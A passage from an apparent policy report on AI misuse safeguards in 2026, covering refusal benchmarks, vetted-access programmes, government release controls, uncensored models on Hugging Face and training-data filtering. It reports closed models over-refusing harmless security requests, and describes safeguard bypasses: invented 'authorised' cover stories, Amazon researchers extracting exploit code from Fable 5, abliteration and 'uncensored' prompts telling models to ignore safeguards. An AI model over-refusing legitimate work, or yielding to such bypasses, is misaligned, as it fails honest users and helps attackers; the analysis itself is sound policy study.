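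Other open-weight models are also permissive. *BioTIER* (2026), another test from SecureBio, includes 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users. In Reflection AI's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%. None of the other ten models refused more than 36%. Strictness seems to affect honest users little, since Beam still answered 97% of the harmless questions. But the models were tested as released, before anyone had retrained them.

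Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Half of them used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten people with Beam got zero points, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but one person in the Kimi group scored 56, which was 85% of that group's total.

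Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support this, because it had no comparison group without AI and was far too small. If one person in a group of ten gets a high score, the true share could be anything from under 1% to over 40%. Reflection AI treats the high score as an outlier that makes the averages unreliable, which is right for estimating how much a typical novice gains. But for a weapon that one person could use to kill thousands, the best plan in the group matters more than the average, and nobody has tested whether that plan would work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

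## Vetted access: who may use the least restricted models

Vetted access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a less restricted model. A model that can help an employee test a company's network can also help somebody who only claims to work there. Without checks, the developer of a closed model must either help both people or refuse both. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on vetted access in 2026, mainly because their models had become so good at hacking.

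### From Project Glasswing to two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access, through a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The participants were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before criminals had one as good. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

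On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was choosing partners largely by how much damage an attack on them would do, so a small firm with excellent security staff would not have qualified.

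Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that a general release would need safeguards it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. A week later it announced that its safeguards were ready. The work must have been well advanced by 2 June, since the company had doubled the staff on it in the month before the launch.

The 9 June release included two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a request triggered a filter, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes people who used Fable 5 to write emails or build websites, so people who work in security or biology presumably ran into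 the filters far more often.

Approved users got Claude Mythos 5 with some filters removed. Glasswing partners could use its hacking ability. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters. This is a sensible design, because a thief who takes over a biologist's account doesn't also get help breaking into computers.

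Access has since widened. In August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the current version through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Individuals can apply too, as Liu describes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

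After the general release of Fable 5, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### How OpenAI and Z.ai choose their users

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, accepts individuals as well as organisations. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes its three levels. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so that they can analyse malware or check that a fix works. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is no better at hacking but refuses fewer requests for help with authorised attacks on a client's systems.

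OpenAI illustrates the difference with a publicly known flaw. The standard model declined to write a working demonstration of it. The model for verified defenders wrote one but would not use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote one and used it on a live system. OpenAI says it still blocks plainly malicious work at the higher levels, such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. But it is often impossible to tell from a conversation whether a system belongs to somebody else. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

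| | Anthropic (Mythos 5 and later) | OpenAI (Trusted Access for Cyber) | Z.ai (GLM-5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | At first, organisations responsible for critical software; later also security teams and life scientists who apply | Individuals and organisations that defend computer systems | Selected security partners |
| What the company checks | The organisation's role and its own security; for applicants, their identity and work | Identity, purpose and, for the most permissive models, protection of the account | Whether the partner works in a controlled environment |
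| What approval unlocks | Help with hacking or with biology, depending on the programme | Fewer refusals, and at the top level authorised attacks on live systems | The model itself, two weeks early |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | OpenAI | Z.ai |

Z.ai's programme is the most like an ordinary preview. It only decided who could use the model first, though Axios calls it tiered access.

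### The cost of refusing everyone

People who have not been through vetting depend on how well a developer's filters separate honest requests from dangerous ones. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested this on seven closed and three open-weight models. They collected 430 flaws, most of them from real software, and made three separate requests about each:

1. Find the flaw in the code and explain it.
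2. Write a demonstration that the flaw is real.
3. Write a working exploit.

That makes 1,290 requests per model. The researchers counted all the explanations as safe and all the exploits as risky. The demonstrations were harder to classify, because some only crash a program and others are nearly a finished attack. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work. The 157 demonstrations that scored 1 or 2 counted as safe and the other 273 as risky, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

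Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the least restrictive of the five, refused only 5 of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost half of them, so people who want to know whether their own programs are safe would often get no answer.

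The other two closed models helped with some risky requests but were poor at telling the safer ones from the more dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer demonstrations but only 76% of the more dangerous ones.

Some of this is a disagreement about what counts as safe. An attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately treats searches for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocks them for Fable 5. The filters also block requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. But in about 18% of comparisons, two experts put the same demonstration on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky, and a filter can't be much more precise than the people who define its task.

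The three open-weight models refused only 15 of 3,870 requests. GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. MiMo's refusals came from its hosting company's filter, so they would not occur on a private computer. On the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, the three models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. The older GLM-5.2 similarly refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

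CyberDualEval found that filters run by the provider, not the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the refusals by closed models. A developer can therefore serve an approved user by relaxing the filter for that account, without training a different model.

The researchers also tried adding an innocent explanation to the request, such as work on a company's security team or a test for a client. In a sample of the tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with 53% of the safe requests when they had no explanation, but with only 37% to 51% when one was added. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the explanations made risky requests more likely to succeed. It refused 55% of them without an explanation, but only 21% with one of the explanations. An unverified explanation can therefore make a strict model less helpful to honest users and a lax model more helpful to dishonest ones. The offender whose logs OALABS analysed had used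 this kind of explanation. An identity check outside the conversation is much harder to get past with a made-up story.

CyberDualEval did not measure how much of the lost help vetted users get back, so it is stronger evidence that vetted-access programmes are needed than that they work.

### The American government's part

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules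 out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a rule that normally restricts sending sensitive goods or technology abroad, and it took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

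The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

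If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced the risk from this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have been more concerned about what else the technique might unlock than about these few flaws. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so others could check its claim, while the government did not publish its reasoning.

Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often than before, although Anthropic says they could do what it blocks with several other models.

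OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reports that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government approved a broad release in July.

By August the administration had completed the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it has not published the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the models covered, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are secret, and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to get information about the framework.

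### Whether this is a licence

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner explains the reasons more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to a licence, but the government now sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets it early and has shown that it can take a model away. OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an order because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

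This argument comes from both the left and the right. Conner works for a progressive think tank, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), an earlier post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the order as a preapproval system in disguise.

"Licence" describes the events of June and July better than "voluntary" does, because OpenAI had a finished product and waited for permission to sell it widely. The administration's best defence is that its order forbids compulsory licensing. The controls on Anthropic also came from separate powers and lasted less than three weeks. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect reasons for a refusal and appeal to a court, but this system lacks those protections.

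Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, but objects to the government doing so in secret and without a law from Congress. As an example of the risk, Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported anything like this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out with a secret list. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but developers can use a public measure, such as computing power, to determine whether their model faces a review. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set by law.

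None of this applies to the models that refuse the fewest requests. The framework leaves out open models, and it relies on cooperation from developers, which American officials can hardly expect from Chinese companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3.

### The arguments over checking users

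The main argument for vetting is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Attackers then cannot use those flaws against people who have installed the fix. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) considered this need for time reason enough to accept the restriction.

Vetting also makes it easier to hold users responsible. A person banned from an ordinary account can open another one, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did, but replacing a verified identity is much harder. If someone uses an approved account in a crime, investigators can start with the account holder's name.

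The most obvious objection to vetting is that it favours organisations that are already powerful. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get an advantage. A security firm with access to Mythos can offer its clients more than an equally skilled competitor without it.

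There was a reasonable case for starting with large organisations, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. A hospital can benefit from a fix that Microsoft made with Mythos without having access to the model. But large partners won't examine the hospital's own booking system. Programmes that let organisations apply for access help with this, as does building the model into a scanning product, which small organisations can use without each getting unrestricted access to the model.

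Foreigners are in a weaker position because the US government can suddenly cut off their access. The June order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a quiet shift of such decisions away from open politics. A foreign electricity company that builds its defences around Mythos would be wise to have a substitute ready.

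Users also lose privacy, because Anthropic now keeps everything that customers send to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including through other companies' services, to spot attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data and logs each time an employee looks at it. The rule covers every user, including those who don't apply for fewer restrictions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". The stored data could also include a defender's descriptions of its own unrepaired flaws, which an attacker would want to steal.

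Approved accounts are also worth stealing. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing. Organisations can instead confirm that they have an equivalent. This should stop thefts that rely on a victim typing a password into a fake page. It would do less against the offender in the OALABS case, who took over a developer's copy of Claude on a computer where it was already running.

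The number of stolen accounts will probably grow as access widens. Suppose each approved organisation has ten users, and criminals take over one account in 2,000 every year. That is one stolen account a year with 200 organisations, and 1,000 with 200,000 organisations. Developers can watch for unusual behaviour and close stolen accounts, but they can't make vetted access both common and very hard to steal. An approved person may also turn to crime, and checks of past conduct can't rule that out.

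### How long a head start lasts

All of these programmes control access to closed models, so they can achieve less once open-weight models catch up. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out less than three months later.

Slow vetting can use up most of the head start that vetted access is supposed to give defenders. The first Glasswing partners had almost five months, but the organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days, minus the time they took to meet the security requirements. Defenders who first got the stronger Mythos 5 through the August expansion had roughly 10 to 14 weeks before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well, came out in November.

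Fixing flaws also uses up the head start. A partner that finds a thousand flaws in its first week may still be fixing them when the open-weight model is released. In that case, more repair staff could help more than a few extra weeks of exclusive access.

Vetted defenders can renew their advantage by moving to a better closed model each time open-weight models catch up with the last one. As long as open-weight models lag behind, defenders can examine their software with a model several months ahead of any that an attacker can download. This helps most with new code, which defenders can check before anyone else sees it.

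The lag also limits how much vetting harms the people it leaves out. A small security firm that can't get Mythos can run GLM-5.3, as Hugging Face ran that model's predecessor when closed models refused to help. The firm is then a few months behind the best-equipped defenders but about level with criminals who use the same model. This is much better than having no capable model, but it depends on open releases, which vetting can't control.

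If officials use the full 30 days to review a model before other trusted partners get it, and open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, the review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of those partners' head start. The government could use those weeks to protect its own systems, but a hospital or water company would have to wait. Z.ai and Moonshot AI would not be obliged to pause their own work during the review.

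## Unrestricted models on Hugging Face and the dispute over public access

People who fail a vetting check, or never apply for one, can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Many of these altered models are on Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models in total, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

Free tools have made it quick to remove safeguards from models, and altered models have multiplied. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, a figure that includes models with labels such as "uncensored".

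The tenfold rise overstates the change, because "abliterated" refers to one fairly new method, and people were already removing safeguards in other ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models of all kinds among more than 700,000 language models on the site. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for dozens of terms in several languages and reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 that remained, only 3,471 were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets.

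| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | 2024 | "Abliterated" models | About 600 |
| Michigan Public | 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three common labels | Over 6,500 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Uncensored language models | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | 2026 | Altered models, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360 |

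The two teams searched in different ways, so the last two rows don't show that growth has stopped. The highest count is only about 0.4% of what Hugging Face hosts.

The models in the 2025 study had been downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. The ten most popular accounted for at least 25 million downloads. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one program can fetch the same model many times. Most people who want an altered model are probably not planning a crime. Some use one to write pornography, and others are tired of refusals to harmless questions. Many may not have sought one out, since the 2026 study also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

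### Models on exposed servers

The security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that maps the internet, studied how people run open-weight models on their own machines by looking for computers running Ollama, a popular program for this. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet that recorded which models each exposed machine offered and what the machine could do with them. The scan produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared over 100 times each and accounted for three quarters of all observations. Far fewer than 175,000 were therefore available at any one time.

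Strangers could use these machines without an account, at the owner's expense, and no provider monitored them for abuse. Nearly half offered models that could use tools. But the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of GLM-5.3's size. Models that small can write phishing emails, but they are unlikely to build a browser exploit.

At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number of unrestricted models was surely higher, because the researchers could see only instructions that were exposed, and a model can also be made unrestricted by altering its weights, without any such instructions.

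This study can't show how much the machines were used for crime, because the researchers didn't see who sent requests or what they asked. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, still treats the study as evidence that hackers are already exploiting thousands of models. SentinelOne's own report mostly describes what attackers could do. Cases such as the agent Markovic describes, which ran entirely on hijacked models, are better evidence of real misuse.

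The study also does not put an upper limit on misuse, because a careful offender would keep his machine closed to the internet and the scan would miss it.

### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in force in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content or close the uploader's account. It also reserves the right to act against things the policy doesn't list as new risks emerge, but ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria for when it can act.

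The word "designed" is important because removing a model's refusals lets it produce malicious code, but the person who removed them may have had another purpose. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which was an easy case because the uploader had advertised it for "offensive cyber" in its name.

The same account still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3 in November, according to Stokel-Walker, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts also offered models advertised for attacks. One was a copy of GLM-5.3 that its creators described as built for offensive cybersecurity and said they had tested on making ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

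The security industry commonly uses "offensive" for work in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Hugging Face may have wanted to protect such work, but this doesn't explain why it removed one model and not the one advertised with ransomware. The simplest explanation is that it acts on individual complaints rather than checking the whole site against a consistent rule.

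GitHub faces a similar problem with code and has a clearer rule. It allows material with both honest and harmful uses, including research on malware and exploits, but doesn't allow people to use its site to directly support an unlawful attack. That rule is easier to apply to activity on GitHub's own servers than to a downloaded model, since Hugging Face can't see how people use a model after they download it.

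Hugging Face can also label a model as unsuitable for some audiences without removing it. In 2025, only 16.5% of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had this label. The site also has models scanned for malicious code, as the Australian regulator eSafety mentions on its page *Hugging Face*, and shows users the results before they download. The scan protects users from a virus hidden in the file but doesn't stop them from misusing the model.

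Hugging Face has acknowledged the conflict between openness and control for years. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* said that openness "faces the tension of less risk control". Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sale should be complete in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia could afford many more moderators, but it sells the chips that run these models, so it benefits when more people use them.

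### What a removal achieves

Removing the altered GLM-5.3 probably made little difference to hacking, because the original already refuses little. Someone who wanted help with an attack could download the official version. Removing an altered copy does more when the original has stronger safeguards. For example, gpt-oss refuses most high-risk biology requests, so an altered copy would be noticeably more permissive.

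Hugging Face also hosts about 2.4 compressed copies for every original altered model, and most people with home computers need the compressed versions. Deleting an original without looking for its copies would therefore barely affect most users. Casper and colleagues list better ways of tracing where a model came from among the open problems for researchers. Removing models would be easier if a site could recognise copies automatically.

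Models also move between sites. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there over a week after that report. Civitai's ban moved much of the problem to a larger site, partly because Hugging Face accepted the models, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if every major site refused them.

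Police operations against criminal services suggest that a removal can be useful even if it doesn't last. Uren lists several malware services that came back within about six months of a police takedown, but the criminals had to spend time and money rebuilding and grew more suspicious of one another. He compares takedowns to mowing a lawn. Altered models are a harder target because a malware service needs servers and people to run it, while a downloaded model keeps working without upkeep.

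Taking down unrestricted copies should work best against the largest models. Many people can remove the safeguards from a small model at home, but few have the hardware to do this with GLM-5.3, so they depend on someone else's copy. Such a copy is also expensive to distribute. At a hypothetical one cent per gigabyte, 10,000 downloads of the 467-gigabyte version would cost the new host about $47,000. Users could share that cost by passing copies among themselves, but downloads would be slower and beginners would have more trouble finding the copies.

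### Weidmann's argument about power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, objects to limits mainly because they would leave unrestricted models in the hands of people who already have power. Companies can switch off their models' safeguards for their own staff, governments and selected customers. He told NPR that restricting everyone else would "lock in power structure forever". If AI comes to do much of the world's research, persuasion and security work, people with full access could use it to protect their position, and the rest would have no comparable tool for challenging them.

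The vetted-access programmes of 2026 support Weidmann's premise. He also objects to the effect on people's thinking when a few companies decide which questions are acceptable. He is preparing to keep Heretic available if hosting sites start removing altered models.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes people who would lose most if downloadable models disappeared. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude has to trust a company with her plans, and governments can ask the company for users' data. Closed models also usually require a bank card, which many people living under authoritarian rule don't have. Gladstein, who has helped activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, says some have built apps for organising protests and helping the families of political prisoners.

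Gladstein makes a strong case for open weights but a weaker one for removing safeguards. A dissident gets the same privacy from an ordinary open-weight model on her own computer as from an altered one. She needs the altered version only if the ordinary one refuses something important, such as advice on avoiding surveillance. This could well happen, particularly if the developer has trained the model to avoid subjects that the developer's government dislikes. But this need is much smaller than her need for privacy. Gladstein also acknowledges that models small enough to run on a phone are not yet good enough for the assistants activists want.

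Defenders have a similar need. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advised companies to set up an open-weight model before they need one. Samuel Hunter, who worries about models that praise bomb plots, says police may also use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. But for most security work, nobody needs an altered copy of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, because the originals rarely refuse.

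There is also some doubt about who gains power from open access. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that open-source software was supposed to free ordinary computer users but mainly freed developers. Unrestricted models could have a similar result because the best ones require expensive hardware or rented servers, so public access may help a criminal with $10,000 more than a dissident with an old phone.

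This doesn't refute Weidmann, since unequal access to a public model is still better for most people than no access. His argument is most convincing for political speech, research and ordinary security work, where a wrong refusal does real damage and one person's misuse has limited effects. It is least convincing for biological weapons, because wider access to them would give nobody a useful check on the powerful, and a single successful attack could harm everyone.

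### Limits on mass distribution

People who want hosts to do more generally accept that a determined criminal can get an unrestricted model anyway. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this differs from offering altered models on a mass scale. He called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". The site gives uploaders free storage, a search page and an audience of millions, and it could refuse these to a particular model without stopping anyone from owning it.

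Most of the benefit would come from people who never look elsewhere, like the attackers who used ChatGPT even though more private tools existed. People who choose the most convenient option may give up when it becomes less convenient. Teenagers and people acting on impulse are probably easier to deter this way than professional thieves.

Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the foundations for abliteration, said he feels "a bit torn" about the models. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against attacks using such models, was more worried and said that the most advanced abilities are now available to anyone, regardless of intent. That was an exaggeration, since open-weight models are still some months behind the most advanced ones.

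A ban on the main sites would mostly harm honest users, who almost certainly outnumber the criminals. Suppose 100,000 people use altered models and 1,000 of them intend to commit crimes. Suppose also that a ban makes 80% of the honest users give up, but only 40% of the offenders, who are more motivated. It would then stop 79,200 honest users and 400 offenders. If each of those offenders would have caused an extra $5,000 of harm a year, the ban prevents $2 million of harm a year, or about $25 for each honest user who loses access. On these invented figures, a ban is worthwhile only if an altered model is worth less than $25 a year to a typical honest user.

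Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows what each side needs to establish. Supporters of a ban have to show that the additional harm per offender is large, as it might be for biology or for the largest hacking models, while opponents have to show that honest users need altered models for work they can't do with ordinary ones.

A narrower rule would burden honest users much less. Hugging Face could remove models advertised for crime, ask for proof of identity before anyone downloads the most dangerous altered models, and leave the rest alone. Uploaders would soon choose harmless-sounding names, as they presumably already do, so the site would have to test what the models can do, at least for the few that are large enough to be dangerous.

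### Preparing for a world where everyone has the model

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals an "unwinnable battle." He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should put less effort into requiring stronger safeguards and banning exports, and more into improving the security of their own systems and those of private companies.

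Uren bases his argument on the offender whose logs OALABS analysed. The man got past the safeguards of closed models by saying he had permission. Uren concludes that no safeguard can separate honest hacking from criminal hacking without knowing the user's intentions, and he thinks a model run at home would have served the man just as well. If safeguards fail even when a company controls the model, removing unrestricted models from one website will not help much.

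Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that society should prepare for dangerous AI abilities before they become widespread. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Adaptation helps regardless of where attackers get their models. A company that installs updates quickly, requires a second proof of identity and keeps good backups is safer whether an attacker uses GLM-5.3, a stolen account for a closed model or no AI at all. Adaptation also doesn't require governments to decide which models are too dangerous or to persuade Chinese companies to cooperate.

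Open-weight models match closed ones within 4 to 7 months, but defenses can take longer to adapt. A hospital, for example, may need years to replace an old system. The businesses with the least money and staff will adapt last, and AI agents have made them worth attacking. Adaptation is also much harder in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and some of the people it would have protected may die before they can get it.

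Uren's argument therefore supports investing in defence more than it supports ending limits on access. However, a country that adapts faster has less need for restrictions that only give it time to adapt.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to build a safeguard that survives in altered copies of a model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what the model knows. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge early in training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

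A filter checks the documents in the training data and removes those it classifies as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues did this in several stages in 2025, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but their filtering also removed many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid. Suppose one in 10,000 of a billion documents is dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of these but wrongly removes 1% of the rest. It removes 95,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, leaving 5,000 dangerous ones in the data.

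Losing 1% of the data would barely affect the model overall. But the texts removed by mistake would mostly be ones that resemble the dangerous texts, so the model could lose much of what it would have learned about viruses.

Many people could accept that loss. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts and methods, which are mostly in scientific texts that a filter can recognise. People who use a model for emails, accounts or programming will never miss them. Medical researchers will, but they could get vetted access to a separate model with that knowledge. A model that has never learned virology can still look facts up online, but it should be worse at judging what it finds or working out why an experiment failed.

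Filtering training data has greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology in several experiments, but it had no clear effect for gpt-oss and has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on details of how developers filter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed. They also may not discover a failure until the end of an expensive training run.

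Hacking is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand how the code works, find where it goes wrong and test the repair. An attacker does nearly the same things before writing an exploit. A developer could leave collections of exploits out of the training data and avoid training the model to find vulnerabilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This would probably make the model worse at hacking for a while. But a model good enough to repair complicated software would still have most of the knowledge an attacker needs, and a model without it would be hard to sell. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

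Developers can remove little from training data to prevent fraud, because scammers write much as honest people do. A filter could remove guides to laundering money, but a model would still learn to write persuasively from novels, advertisements and ordinary letters.

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes, or try to remove some of what it has learned. Casper and colleagues warn that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only make tampering take more work. Still, if removing the safeguards took weeks and tens of thousands of dollars, almost no individual would do it. But one skilled person could share an altered copy, so the benefit would depend partly on whether sites like Hugging Face agreed to host it.

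No method can remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded, and some of these models beat experts on written questions about human pathogens. Filtering the training data for the next generation could keep newer models from adding to that knowledge, but only if every leading developer of open-weight models does it.

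## Where laws and company policies place the line for serious harm

Before a government could require every developer to filter its training data or withhold a model, it would have to decide which harms are serious enough to justify that. California, New York, the European Union and the largest AI companies have each written a definition of such harms.

### California and New York

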